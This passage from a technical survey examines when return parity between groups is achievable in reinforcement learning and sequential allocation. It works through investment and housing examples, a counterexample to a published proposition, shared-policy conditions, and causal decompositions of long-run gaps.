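To prove it, suppose a planner maximises w_A × J_A + w_B × J_B, where both weights are positive and add up to 1. Let group A have the higher maximum, so M_A ≥ M_B. Without a parity rule, the planner gives each group its own maximum, because raising one group's return does not lower the other's. Under exact parity, both returns equal some number c, so the weighted sum is also c. If the intervals overlap, the planner therefore chooses the largest c that lies in both, which is M_B, the smaller maximum.

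Group B receives M_B with or without the rule. Group A loses M_A − M_B, which is 3.44 in case 1. This holds for any positive weights, so even a planner who weights group B a hundred times as heavily as group A makes the same choice.

Allowing a gap of up to ε can reduce the loss, but group A still bears it. If such a gap is achievable, group B still receives M_B, and group A receives the lower of M_B + ε and M_A. In case 2, where exact parity is impossible, a planner who minimises the gap lowers group A's expected return from 8.18 to 6.43 and again leaves group B's at 4.74.

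Chi and colleagues maximise a weighted average of this form, so an exact solution to their problem with group-specific policies and ε = 0 never raises the worse-off group's expected return.

The proof fails if the decision-maker pursues another reward. Suppose the agency in case 1 is a company that earns 1 for every period a person spends in the good state and pays 1 for every investment. Always investing in a member of group A earns it 6.36 on average. Doing the same for a member of group B would lose it 0.53, because they take so much longer to rise. Without a parity rule, the company therefore invests only in group A, and the returns are 8.18 for group A and 0 for group B.

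If the groups are equally large, the company's best response to a parity rule is to give both groups 4.74. It now earns 3.68 on each member of group A and loses 0.53 on each member of group B, which is better than investing in nobody. The rule raises group B's return by 4.74. But if group B makes up more than seven-eighths of the population, its losses outweigh the gains from group A at every common level above 0. The company then satisfies the rule by investing in nobody, and both groups receive 0.

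Wen and colleagues simulated a lender whose profit conflicts with parity in this way, estimating some parameters from credit-score data and choosing others by hand. In the 2019 preprint, a lender who ignored race had a reward of 10.43 and a gap of 0.42 between white applicants and the minority group, both measured as average reward per period. A policy trained to keep the gap to 0.1 closed most of it and lowered the lender's reward by about 0.3 per cent, to 10.40. Wen and colleagues report the gap but not each group's return, so it is unclear how much of the change came from more loans to the minority group and how much from fewer loans to white applicants. A policy that approved everyone with the same probability removed the gap but reduced the lender's reward to 10.00.

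The proof also needs both weights to be positive. A planner who gives group B no weight may leave its return at 0, and parity would then raise it. Competition between the groups is another exception, because giving less to one group can free resources for the other. In an experiment in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025), one agent divided its time between groups, and total reward was highest when it stayed with one group indefinitely. Guaranteeing every group an average reward of at least 0.04 raised the rewards of the neglected groups. As that minimum increased, the total fell until all groups received the same reward.

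### A check of Proposition 3.2

Chi and colleagues propose a different test in their Proposition 3.2, which is meant to give a sufficient condition for the two groups' optimal policies to satisfy ε-return parity. The two-state counterexample, which can be checked by hand, shows that the condition is not sufficient.

It involves non-negative numbers called multipliers: ρ̂_A(s,a) and ρ̂_B(s,a) for every state and action, and two more, b_A and b_B. It requires a state sᵢ for which three inequalities hold:

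1. Σₐ ρ̂_A(sᵢ,a) − γ Σ T_A(sᵢ | s,a) ρ̂_A(s,a) > (b_A − b_B) μ_A(sᵢ)
2. Σₐ ρ̂_B(sᵢ,a) − γ Σ T_B(sᵢ | s,a) ρ̂_B(s,a) > (b_B − b_A) μ_B(sᵢ)
3. Σ ρ̂_A(s,a) r_A(s,a) + Σ ρ̂_B(s,a) r_B(s,a) ≤ (b_A + b_B) ε

Read literally, the proposition's "for all" requires such a state for every choice of multipliers, including all zeros. With all zeros, both sides of the first inequality are 0 in every state, so the strict inequality fails. No pair of MDPs can therefore meet the condition, and the proposition is vacuously true.

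A more generous reading asks for only one suitable choice of multipliers. In the two-state counterexample, s₂ has a reward of 0 and nobody enters or leaves it. Choose any action, set ρ̂_A and ρ̂_B to 1 for that action in s₂, and set everything else to 0. At γ = 0.9, the inequalities at sᵢ = s₂ are as follows:

| Inequality | All multipliers zero | Unit mass on s₂ for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 > 0, false | 0.1 > 0, true |
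| 2 | 0 > 0, false | 0.1 > 0, true |
| 3 | 0 ≤ 0, true | 0 ≤ 0, true |

All three hold with unit mass on s₂ for any ε, including 0. Under this reading, the proposition is false, because it implies that the groups' optimal policies satisfy exact parity, while the gap is c under every policy.

The main error is in the linear programme at the start of the proof. Its unknowns are values V(s), one for each state and group, and its constraints are

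V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s,a) V(s′) for every state and action

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that any V that satisfies these constraints is at least as large as the true optimal value in every state. Without a fairness rule, the programme still finds the true value because it minimises V. Chi and colleagues add the constraint that the groups' average starting values differ by at most ε. The programme can meet this constraint by setting one group's values above their true optimum.

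In the two-state counterexample, group A's value in s₁ must be at least c. Group B's true value in s₂ is 0, but the constraints also allow V(s₂) = c, since c ≥ 0 + γc. With c = 10, ε = 0 and groups of equal size, the programme's solution assigns 10 to both groups, for an average of 10. The true returns are 10 for group A and 0 for group B, an average of 5, and no policy can give group B more than 0.

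The proof also contains a slip in logic. It relies on Farkas' lemma, by which a system of linear inequalities either has a non-negative solution or has multipliers that prove there is none. The multipliers must meet several requirements together, so they are ruled out if any one requirement fails. Chi and colleagues instead require all of them to fail at once, which is why the condition as written is wrong at zero.

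Correcting the logic would not fix the test, because the corrected condition would always be true, even when parity is impossible. Adding a constant k ≥ 0 to all of one group's values preserves every constraint on them, because k ≥ γk. We can therefore always raise the lower group's values until the two starting averages agree, so the programme has a solution for every pair of groups.

Wen and colleagues had avoided this error by placing the parity constraint on occupancy measures, noting that the usual equation for optimal values may fail under such a constraint. A return calculated from an occupancy measure can't be too high, because some policy achieves it.

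The interval endpoints can be used to correct Proposition 3.2. The policies that maximise each group's return satisfy ε-return parity exactly when M_A and M_B differ by at most ε. In case 1 of the investment example, M_A and M_B differ by 3.44, so the maximising policies violate ε-return parity for any ε below 3.44, even though other policies achieve exact parity. The error in Proposition 3.2 does not affect the impossibility result in Proposition 3.1 or the theorem on which Chi and colleagues base their algorithms, because both are proved separately.

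## When both groups must share one policy or one budget

If the groups' achievable ranges overlap, a decision-maker who can set each group's return separately can make the returns equal. With a shared policy, the returns can't be set separately, because every change to the policy affects both groups. The same is true of a shared budget, because money spent on one group is no longer available for the other.

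### The sign condition

For a shared policy π, let D(π) = J_A(π) − J_B(π), so parity means D(π) = 0. If the groups' ranges of achievable returns overlap, both groups can reach the same return, but they may need different policies to do so. In case 1 of the investment example, the agency can reach parity at 4.74 only by investing less in group A than in group B.

Parity under a shared policy is possible if and only if D is at most zero for some permitted policy and at least zero for some permitted policy. A policy with D = 0 meets both requirements, so they are necessary. To see that they are sufficient, take a policy π₀ with D ≤ 0 and a policy π₁ with D ≥ 0, and move gradually from one to the other through the policies (1−t)π₀ + tπ₁, which average the action probabilities in each state. Each of these is a shared policy. The expected return is

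J(π) = μᵀ(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π

where r_π lists the expected reward in each state. The inverse exists because γ is below 1, and it varies continuously with π. D therefore changes continuously as t goes from 0 to 1, and it must be zero somewhere on the way. If D_min and D_max are its lowest and highest values,

smallest possible gap = max(0, D_min, −D_max)

The argument applies only when the set of policies is connected, meaning that a continuous path within the set joins any two policies. The set of deterministic policies is not connected, so D can jump from negative to positive without ever being zero.

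Requiring both groups to share one policy matters when their members pass through the same states and respond differently to the same actions. If the groups never occupy the same state, the requirement has no effect, because the policy can still treat each group separately. In the two-state counterexample, only group A occupies s₁, so a rule for s₁ applies only to group A.

### The investment example with a shared policy

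In case 1, investment raises a person's chance of leaving the bad state from 0 to 0.5 per period in group A, and from 0 to 0.1 in group B. If the agency invests with probability p in everyone in the bad state, the returns are

J_A = 4.5p/(0.1 + 0.45p) and J_B = 0.9p/(0.1 + 0.09p)

| p | Return of A | Return of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.033 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.84 | 3.46 |
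| 0.5 | 6.92 | 3.10 | 3.82 |
| 1 | 8.18 | 4.74 | 3.44 |

D is positive for every p above 0, so exact parity holds only if the agency helps nobody and both groups receive 0 instead of 4.74.

Tolerating some gap between the groups' returns softens this result, but a slightly stricter tolerance can sharply reduce returns because the gap rises and then falls as p increases. A tolerance of 3.45 allows the agency to invest in everyone, but lowering it to 3.44 limits p to about 0.25 and cuts the return of group B, the worse-off group, by more than half, from 4.74 to 1.81.

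In case 2, where group A also rises with probability 0.2 without investment, minimising the gap leads to the opposite policy. The gap is 6.43 if the agency never invests and falls steadily to 3.44 if it always does. Among shared policies that depend only on the state, the one with the smallest gap therefore gives both groups their highest returns.

Because D can rise and fall, checking only the deterministic policies may miss a fair one. Suppose that in case 1 each member of group B also receives 0.36 per period from a source outside the agency's control, which adds 3.6 to the group's return. Group B is then ahead by 3.6 if the agency never invests and by 0.16 if it always invests. At p = 0.5, however, group A is ahead by 0.22. The returns must therefore be equal at some p on each side of 0.5, and these values are about 0.29 and 0.84. At the higher value both groups receive 7.91.

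### Drawing a policy at random at the start

The agency could also draw a policy once for each person and keep to it, instead of tossing a coin in every period. The difference in expected returns is then an average of D over the policies in the draw, so it stays between D_min and D_max. A draw at the start therefore cannot produce parity if D has the same sign for every shared policy, and in case 1 parity still requires helping nobody.

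The draw can raise both groups' returns at a given tolerance. With a tolerance of 1, tossing a coin in every period gives group A a return of 1.29 and group B 0.29. If the agency instead selects 29 per cent of people at random, always invests in them and never invests in the rest, the returns are 2.38 and 1.38. Group B receives almost five times as much, and the gap is still 1. Group B does better under the draw because sustained investment gives its members time to catch up, while interrupted investment favours group A, whose members rise quickly.

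Drawing a policy at random also helps a decision-maker who can use only deterministic policies. If D is −1 under one policy and 2 under another, choosing the first with probability 2/3 makes the expected returns equal. But if a single draw sets the policy for the whole population, one group will have a higher expected return afterwards, so the equality holds only before the draw.

To carry out a draw for each person, the agency must remember whom it selected. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a random draw among policies that use only the current observation and the date may not be equivalent to any single policy of that type, because such a policy cannot link its random choices in different periods. The paper also considers a decision-maker who wants the highest return in the worst of n models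 over a fixed number of periods. A draw from n deterministic policies, which may use memory, achieves this, so two policies suffice for two groups.

### How a policy with memory may infer the group

A person's history can reveal their group even if the decision-maker never sees a group label. In case 1, suppose the groups are equally large and the agency has invested in someone five times without success. The chance of five failures is about 3 per cent in group A and 59 per cent in group B, so the person has a 95 per cent chance of being in group B.

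This knowledge comes too late to produce parity in the example. To see why, we can pair one person from each group and use the same random number between 0 and 1 for both in each period. After an investment, the person from group A rises if the number is below 0.5, and the person from group B rises if it is below 0.1. While both are in the bad state, they have the same history, so a shared policy treats them alike. The person from group A therefore never rises later than the person from group B, and sometimes rises earlier. This holds for every shared policy that ever invests, however much memory it has.

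In other models people return to the same state many times, and memory can do much more. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a treatment guideline for two populations of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart. They describe a policy that first repeats an action whose effects differ between the populations, counts how often a particular result follows, guesses the population and then switches to the best policy for it. If the result has probability d₁ in one population and d₂ in the other, the guess is wrong with probability at most δ after

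K = 2 ln(1/δ)/(d₁ − d₂)²

observations. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 and an error of 5 per cent, 38 observations are enough.

Raskin and Sankur study goals such as eventually reaching a healthy state, for which delay does not matter. With discounting and one observation per period, 1.8 per cent of the total weight remains after 38 periods at γ = 0.9, compared with 68 per cent at γ = 0.99. A patient decision-maker can therefore infer a person's group and come close to a group-specific policy while formally applying one rule to everyone. If the shared policy was meant to stop people from being treated according to their group, this inference defeats its purpose.

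### The difficulty of finding the best shared policy

With group-specific policies, solving each group's MDP separately shows whether parity is possible. With a shared policy, the sign condition requires the maximum and minimum of D, which the usual methods do not find. A linear programme would have to constrain both groups to the same action probabilities in each state. In terms of occupancy measures, this constraint equates ratios of unknowns, so it isn't linear. Dynamic programming has a related problem, which *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) points out for maximising mean return across several models. The value function no longer gives the value of being in a state, because the decision-maker does not know which model applies.

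Theorem 9 of *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (Brown, 2022) states a hardness result for that task. The MDPs share their states, actions and number of periods but may differ in everything else. With three or more periods, deciding whether one policy can earn an average reward of at least R across them is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The theorem also states that guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the best possible average is NP-hard. Randomising does not help, because any randomised policy can be converted into a deterministic one, which may depend on the period, without lowering the average.

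The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause has a form such as "x or not y or z". Each variable becomes a state, and the action taken there sets the variable's value. Each clause becomes six MDPs, one for each order of its three variables. In each MDP, a person visits the variables' states in that order, one per period, and earns a reward of 1 on reaching a variable whose value satisfies the clause.

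The proof has a gap, because Brown allows a policy to choose different actions in the same state in different periods. For example, with five variables, the clauses can require that among any three variables at least one is true and at least one is false. No assignment satisfies all the clauses, since three of the five values always agree. But a policy that chooses "true" in the first period and "false" in the second earns 1 in every MDP. The proof works for policies that always choose the same action in the same state. For policies that depend on the period, the proof of NP-completeness can be repaired by adding MDPs that give the full reward only if each variable keeps its value between periods. The 7/8 bound would need a separate argument.

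Even for policies that ignore the date, the theorem does not directly concern parity between two groups, because the number of MDPs grows with the number of clauses and the goal is the highest average reward. Raskin and Sankur come closer by proving that, with just two models, it is NP-hard to decide whether one policy can reach a target with a required probability in each. This resembles asking whether a shared policy can give both groups some minimum return, but it isn't the sign condition. Bovy and colleagues report that maximising reward in the worst of many models is harder still in general. If policies may use memory, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the input size.

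Searching for parity is still possible in small models. Case 1 has only one unknown probability, so a graph of D shows whether any policy achieves parity. In larger models, coordinate ascent improves one part of a policy at a time while holding the rest fixed. It may stop when no change to a single part improves the policy, so its failure to find parity does not prove that parity is impossible.

### A formula for a single decision

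With only one decision, the sign condition becomes a formula. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask when a policy can choose actions with the same probabilities for both groups and also give them equal expected outcomes. Equal actions don't guarantee equal outcomes. For example, two drivers may pay the same premium while the insurer approves claims from one driver's group more often.

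Consider people with the same recorded characteristics, and let g₀ and g₁ be group A's expected outcome minus group B's under actions 0 and 1. If the policy takes action 1 with probability p, the difference between the groups is (1−p)g₀ + p g₁. Setting this to zero gives

p = g₀/(g₀ − g₁)

If action 0 gives group A 0.6 and group B 0.3, and action 1 gives them 0.5 and 0.7, then g₀ = 0.3 and g₁ = −0.2. The formula gives p = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and both groups receive 0.54:

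- Group A: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54
- Group B: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54

With group-specific probabilities, both could receive 0.6, so here the shared policy costs each group 0.06.

If group B's outcome under action 1 were 0.4 instead of 0.7, group A would be ahead under both actions. The formula would give p = 0.3/(0.3 − 0.1) = 1.5, which is not a probability, so there would be no solution. If g₀ and g₁ are equal, the denominator is zero. Every probability then works if g₀ and g₁ are both zero, and none works otherwise.

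With more than two actions, a shared policy can equalise the groups' expected returns unless the same group has the higher expected return under every action. Checking each action separately is enough because the difference between the groups' expected returns is linear in the action probabilities. In the repeated investment example the difference is not linear, which is why both deterministic policies could favour group B while a policy with action probabilities between theirs favoured group A.

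Bian and colleagues' condition requires equality at every combination of recorded characteristics, so it can fail even when return parity is possible. Return parity compares only group averages, which means an advantage for group A among some people can offset an advantage for group B among others.

### A shared budget

Even if each group has its own policy, a shared budget may prevent the groups from reaching the endpoints of their separate ranges at the same time. The sign condition still applies if D is defined for the pair of policies. If the budget limits expected discounted spending, it adds one linear constraint on the occupancy measures. The permitted pairs of occupancy measures then form a convex polytope on which D is linear, so two linear programmes can find D_min and D_max.

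Jo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems*, analyse a one-step version of the problem, using housing for homeless people in Los Angeles as the example. In 2022, the county had over 69,000 homeless people but only around 30,000 permanent housing units. They assume that housing never lowers a person's expected outcome, so no allocation can take a group below its baseline, the share of its members who would do well without help. They prove that equal treatment rates and equal outcomes are compatible only if the group with the lower baseline benefits more from treatment, by exactly enough to offset the difference in baselines. Basing the allocation on a risk score does not generally solve the problem, even if the score is accurate.

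In their worked example the baselines are 0.6 and 0.4, and the allocation can depend only on which of two risk levels a person has. Parity is impossible if the most that such an allocation can shift in favour of the worse-off group is less than 0.2. To put numbers on this, suppose that housing helps only high-risk people, who make up 30 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B. Housing all of them closes the gap by half of the benefit per person. If there is enough housing for everyone, the possibilities are as follows:

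| Benefit to a high-risk person | Risk level only | Risk level and group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | parity at 0.72 | parity at up to 0.75 |
| 0.3 | gap of at least 0.05 | parity at up to 0.64 |
| 0.2 | gap of at least 0.10 | gap of at least 0.04 |

In the bottom row, no allocation can close the baseline gap between the groups. Housing every high-risk member of group B raises its outcome only to 0.56, while group A's is 0.6 without any help.

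Jo and colleagues prove that parity is possible when a policy can use group status, if treating everyone in the worse-off group would at least cover the baseline difference. The benefits of 0.5 and 0.3 both meet this condition, but the result assumes that there is enough housing to treat the whole group. If the benefit is 0.5 and the groups are equally large, raising group B from 0.4 to 0.6 requires housing for 40 per cent of its members, or 20 per cent of the population. With housing for only 10 per cent of the population, group B can reach at most 0.5, and no allocation achieves parity.

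At exactly 20 per cent, parity helps the worse-off group. If the agency ignores group status and gives the housing to high-risk people at random, the outcomes are about 0.65 for group A and 0.55 for group B. If it gives all the housing to high-risk members of group B, both groups have 0.6 and the average outcome is unchanged. With enough housing for everyone, the agency could raise group A to 0.75 and group B to 0.80, and parity would then lower group B's outcome without benefiting group A.

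*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) tests allocation rules on housing records from Los Angeles. A good outcome meant not returning to homelessness within two years. The method gives each type of housing a penalty that reflects its scarcity, and each person joins the queue for the option with the highest estimated outcome minus its penalty. A fairness constraint changes the weight on a group's estimated outcomes, which makes its members more or less likely to qualify.

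They fitted the rules to people assessed from 2015 to 2017 and evaluated them on people assessed in 2018 and 2019. The version with an outcome constraint produced good outcomes for an estimated 62.53 per cent of people, against 59.46 per cent under the historical allocation. Outcomes improved for Black, Hispanic and White people. The constraint required only that minority groups do at least as well as White people, and the historical allocation already met it. The version without any fairness constraint also met it and produced good outcomes for the same estimated percentage of people, so the improvement came from matching people to housing better. The estimates depend on a statistical model of how people would have fared with housing they did not receive.

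## Which gaps fade over time and which persist

The return gap combines the rewards from every step into one number, so it does not show whether the groups' rewards converge over time. An inherited gap comes from different starting states and may fade as people move between states. If the groups' transitions or rewards differ, the environment can keep producing a gap long after the starting states no longer matter.

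### Unequal starts

In the two-state counterexample, the inherited gap lasts forever because nobody can leave the state they start in. Suppose instead that each person switches state with probability p in every period, whatever the decision-maker does. As before, the reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state, and group A starts in the good state while group B starts in the bad one.

If a share x of a group is in the good state now, the share in the next period is (1−p)x + p(1−x), or p + (1−2p)x. The difference between the groups' shares is 1 at the start, and each period multiplies it by 1−2p. The return gap is therefore

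1 + γ(1−2p) + γ²(1−2p)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1−2p))

At γ = 0.9 this gives:

| p | Return of A | Return of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 7.63 | 2.37 | 5.26 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

At p = 0.5, the gap in expected reward disappears after one period, so the groups differ only in their first reward. At p = 0.05, group A's lead falls from 1 to 0.35 after ten periods and to 0.12 after twenty.

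Even when the lead has almost gone, the early losses still count towards group B's return. Group B would have to be ahead later for the returns to be equal. An extra reward of 0.53 per period from the start would make up for a gap of 5.26. If the extra reward began ten periods later, it would have to be 1.51 per period, which is more than the good state provides.

### Gaps that the environment keeps producing

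Now suppose both groups start in the good state but have different transitions. Members of group A rise from the bad state with probability 0.2 and fall from the good state with probability 0.1. Members of group B rise with probability 0.1 and fall with probability 0.2. In the long run, the share of a group in the good state is its probability of rising divided by the sum of its two probabilities, which is 2/3 for group A and 1/3 for group B. The difference in expected reward per period starts at 0 and grows towards 1/3, so the gap never closes.

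The following table compares this gap with the inherited gap at p = 0.05:

| γ | Inherited gap | Share of A's return | Produced gap | Share of A's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 69% | 2.43 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 9.17 | 17% | 32.2 | 48% |
| 0.999 | 9.91 | 2% | 332 | 50% |

As γ approaches 1, both groups' returns grow without limit, but the inherited gap approaches 1/(2p), which is 10 here, so it shrinks toward zero as a share of return. The produced gap grows with the returns and approaches half of group A's return.

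For a patient decision-maker, it therefore matters greatly whether the tolerance applies to total return or to average reward per period. A tolerance of 5 on total return rules out the inherited gap at every γ in the table. On average reward per period, the scale Wen and colleagues use, the same gap falls from 0.53 at γ = 0.9 to 0.01 at γ = 0.999, where it would meet a tolerance of 0.05.

The two kinds of gap can occur together. If group A starts in the good state and group B in the bad one, with the unequal transitions above, the gap at γ = 0.9 is 5.14, of which unequal starts account for 2.70 and unequal transitions for 2.43. At γ = 0.99 the transitions account for 91 per cent of the gap, so the main cause depends on how heavily the decision-maker weights future rewards.

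More generally, under a fixed policy in any finite model, the return gap is the difference between the groups' long-run average rewards, divided by 1−γ, plus a term that stays bounded as γ approaches 1. The gap persists if the long-run averages differ, which different transitions alone do not guarantee. In case 1 of the investment example, the agency can always invest in everyone. Members of group A then take two periods on average to reach steady work and members of group B take ten, but everyone gets there and stays there. The gap is 3.44 at γ = 0.9 and does not exceed 8 for any γ below 1.

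Different rewards can also produce a lasting gap, as in the one-state counterexample.

### Attributing a gap to its sources

In practice an analyst has to work out what caused an observed gap. Chi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the return gap with three terms: the distance between the groups' reward functions, the difference between their policies, and the difference in how much time the groups spend in each state. An analyst can't use this kind of bound to determine how much each term contributes to the gap, because a term can be large when the gap is zero. In case 1, for example, the agency reaches exact parity with different policies for the two groups.

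Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, use causal inference to obtain an exact split. They write the return gap as the discounted sum of the reward gaps in each period, and divide each reward gap into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in group B's expected reward if its members kept their states and actions but received rewards by group A's rule:

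direct effect = Σ [E(R | A, s, a) − E(R | B, s, a)] × Pr(s, a | B)

The rest of the reward gap is indirect and arises because the groups are in different states or receive different actions. The same formula, with the next state in place of the reward R, measures whether group membership directly affects which state people move to next.

Deng and colleagues define dynamics fairness as the absence of any direct influence of group membership on the reward or the next state. If an environment meets this condition, a gap can come only from unequal present states or from the decisions. In the switching example, both direct effects are zero, and the whole gap comes from the starting states. With the unequal transitions, the direct effect on reward is still zero, but the direct effect on the next state is 0.1 (coding the good state as 1 and the bad state as 0), because members of group A are 10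 percentage points more likely to be in the good state next period, whichever state they are in now.

An analyst can estimate these effects from ordinary data if no unrecorded factor influences both the states or actions and what follows from them. Group A must also appear in the states where group B is found, since the formula uses group A's average reward there. In the two-state counterexample, the groups never share a state. A rule that rewards group A more and a rule that rewards s₁ more fit the data equally well, so the method cannot distinguish an unfair environment from an inherited gap.

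A direct effect of zero does not prove dynamics fairness either, because effects in different states can cancel. Suppose members of group B switch between a good state and a bad state with probability 0.2, and members of group A with probability 0.1. Group A's members are more likely to stay in the good state and less likely to leave the bad one. If group B is split evenly between the states, the average direct effect on the next state is zero.

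In a simulated problem of allocating resources to incidents such as rat infestations, Deng and colleagues varied the advantage built into the environment across 64 experiments. The estimated direct effects were close to zero when the groups faced the same rules and grew as the advantage increased.

They also conclude that if an environment violates dynamics fairness, equal long-term well-being requires treating the groups differently, but this is not always true. In the variant of case 1 where group B has an outside income, a shared policy can achieve parity because the extra income offsets group B's slower progress. Where actions affect no one, treating the groups differently does not help.

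### Separating the policy from the environment

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, ask how much of a gap the policy itself causes. They measure the total change in a person's qualifications over the sequence of decisions, instead of the total reward, and divide the gap between groups into parts using two hypothetical policies. One never gives anyone the treatment, such as a loan or training. Under the other, people move between states as they do under the real policy, but each period's gain is what it would have been without treatment in that period.

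The difference then has three components:

- The direct policy effect is the immediate gain from treatment in group A minus that in group B.
- The indirect policy effect arises because earlier treatment has changed the states people are in.
- The spurious policy effect is the difference that would have arisen if nobody had ever received treatment.

(In the printed formulas for the direct and indirect effects, one term for the disadvantaged group carries the other group's label. Taken literally, the direct effect would always equal the whole gap.)

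Case 2 of the investment example, where investment raises the chance of finding steady work from 0.2 to 0.5 per period in group A and from 0 to 0.1 in group B, shows how this works. Count a move into steady work as a gain of 1, without discounting, and let the agency always invest:

| Component | After two periods | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Direct policy effect | 0.26 | −0.40 |
| Indirect policy effect | −0.06 | −0.60 |
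| Spurious policy effect | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Total difference in gain | 0.56 | 0 |

After two periods, 75 per cent of group A and 19 per cent of group B have steady work. Most of that difference would have arisen without the agency. In the long run, everyone in group A and nobody in group B would find work unaided, so the spurious effect is 1. The agency's investment offsets all of it. The indirect effect is negative because investment moves members of group A into work early, which leaves them nothing to gain unaided later.

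The split depends on using "no treatment" as the baseline. If the baseline were investing in everyone, the entire 0.56 would count as spurious. No treatment is a natural baseline for loans, but less so for a choice between two kinds of schooling.

Equal gains also keep groups unequal if they started that way. In the switching example, group A's expected qualification falls by 0.5 in the long run and group B's rises by 0.5, so the groups become equal even though their gains differ by 1. Lear and Zhang therefore offer a second version that adds the initial difference to the gains, assuming no outside factor affects both group membership and initial qualifications. They trained policies in a lending simulator that took repayment probabilities from two loan datasets. Training changed the direct effect more than the indirect effect, which suggests the delayed consequences of decisions are harder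 to correct.

### Long-run qualification rates

Whether a policy can close a lasting gap depends on how much its decisions change the groups' long-run positions. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) studies this in a model where each person is either qualified or unqualified, for example able or unable to repay a loan. The lender sees only a feature such as a credit score and approves everyone above a threshold. A person's chance of being qualified in the next period depends on their group, whether they are qualified now, and the lender's decision.

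A group's qualification rate is at equilibrium when as many people become qualified as cease to be. If unqualified people become qualified with probability u and qualified people lose their qualification with probability v, the equilibrium rate is u/(u+v). The lender can influence both probabilities through its threshold, so each group has a range of possible long-run rates. Take these illustrative chances of being qualified next period:

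| Group | Unqualified, refused | Unqualified, approved | Qualified, refused | Qualified, approved | Long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 25% to 75% |
| B | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 11% to 50% |
| B, less responsive | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 8% to 20% |

Refusing everyone gives the lower end of each range, and approving everyone gives the upper end. The ranges in the top two rows overlap from 25 to 50 per cent, so thresholds can bring both groups to the same rate anywhere in that overlap. If group B has the chances in the bottom row, no threshold policy can make the long-run rates equal.

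This is Proposition 2 of Zhang and colleagues, the long-run counterpart of the overlap condition for returns. (Zhang and colleagues present the intervals as ranges of the qualification rate, but their formula gives the ratio of unqualified to qualified people.) The result assumes that thresholds are group-specific, that approval either helps both qualified and unqualified people or harms both, and that every transition probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. The last assumption rules out absorbing states, so an unequal start cannot leave anyone permanently stuck in one state.

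A lender that maximises immediate profit under a fairness rule may not find these thresholds. Zhang and colleagues examine rules that equalise, in every period, either overall approval rates or approval rates among the qualified. Suppose the groups differ only in their transitions and the equilibrium is unique. Both rules then narrow the long-run gap in qualification rates or leave it unchanged if approval helps people to become or stay qualified, and widen it or leave it unchanged if approval weakens the motivation to stay qualified. When the groups would have reached equal qualification rates without a rule, but equally qualified people in the two groups have different score distributions, either rule makes those rates unequal.

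Some gaps keep fluctuating instead of fading or settling. In simulations based on criminal-justice records, which used reoffending rates in place of qualification rates, reoffending rates oscillated for 29 per cent of the sets of transitions in which detention lowered later reoffending.

According to *From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality* (2018), affirmative action that accepts too few qualified people guarantees that groups become equally qualified in the long run, but it reduces the institution's utility and may lower the population's overall qualification level. Accepting too many unqualified people does not guarantee equality, but when it does lead to equality, the population becomes more qualified.

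### Steering to a fair stationary state

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, search for a policy with a stationary distribution, one that stays the same from period to period, that satisfies a chosen fairness condition. They also constrain the policy so that the population converges to this distribution from any starting point.

These constraints come from a standard theorem on Markov chains. A chain with finitely many states converges to a single stationary distribution if people can eventually get from any state to any other and do not return to states in a fixed cycle. The switching example meets both conditions when p is between 0 and 1. At p = 0 people cannot change state, and at p = 1 they alternate for ever. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In case 1 of the investment example nobody leaves steady work,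 yet everyone ends up there if the agency always invests.

Convergence does not make the groups equal. With the unequal transitions above, one group converges to 2/3 and the other to 1/3, wherever they start. The gap can close in Rateike and colleagues' work because they also assume that some policy gives both groups stationary distributions that meet the fairness condition. The policymaker must also know the transition probabilities, and these must stay constant for long enough.

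In a simulation with credit scores in four bands, one policy was run for 200 periods from each of ten random starting distributions, and the population reached the same distribution each time. The initial scores and repayment rates came from real data, but the transitions were assumed. The study also compared a policy that maximised profit while limiting unequal approval among people able to repay with one that maximised the population's ability to repay. Measured by inequality in approval among people able to repay, the second policy was fairer for about 40 periods and then became highly unfair. A short trial could therefore have favoured the wrong policy for a long-run fairness goal.

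### Investment and the score ceiling

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) gives the most optimistic result. In its model, each person has a score, and people with higher scores are more likely to succeed if selected. A success raises both the person's score and the decision-maker's utility, and a failure lowers both. Fairness requires the groups' mean scores to be close at the end. With a single decision, meeting this requirement can take away nearly all of the decision-maker's utility, even when the groups start with almost identical scores.

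Over many decisions, an investment policy can do much better. It selects everyone whose score is expected to rise, including people currently unprofitable. Their scores drift upwards until they reach the maximum. The decision-maker bears the early losses once, then profits from high-scoring people in every later period.

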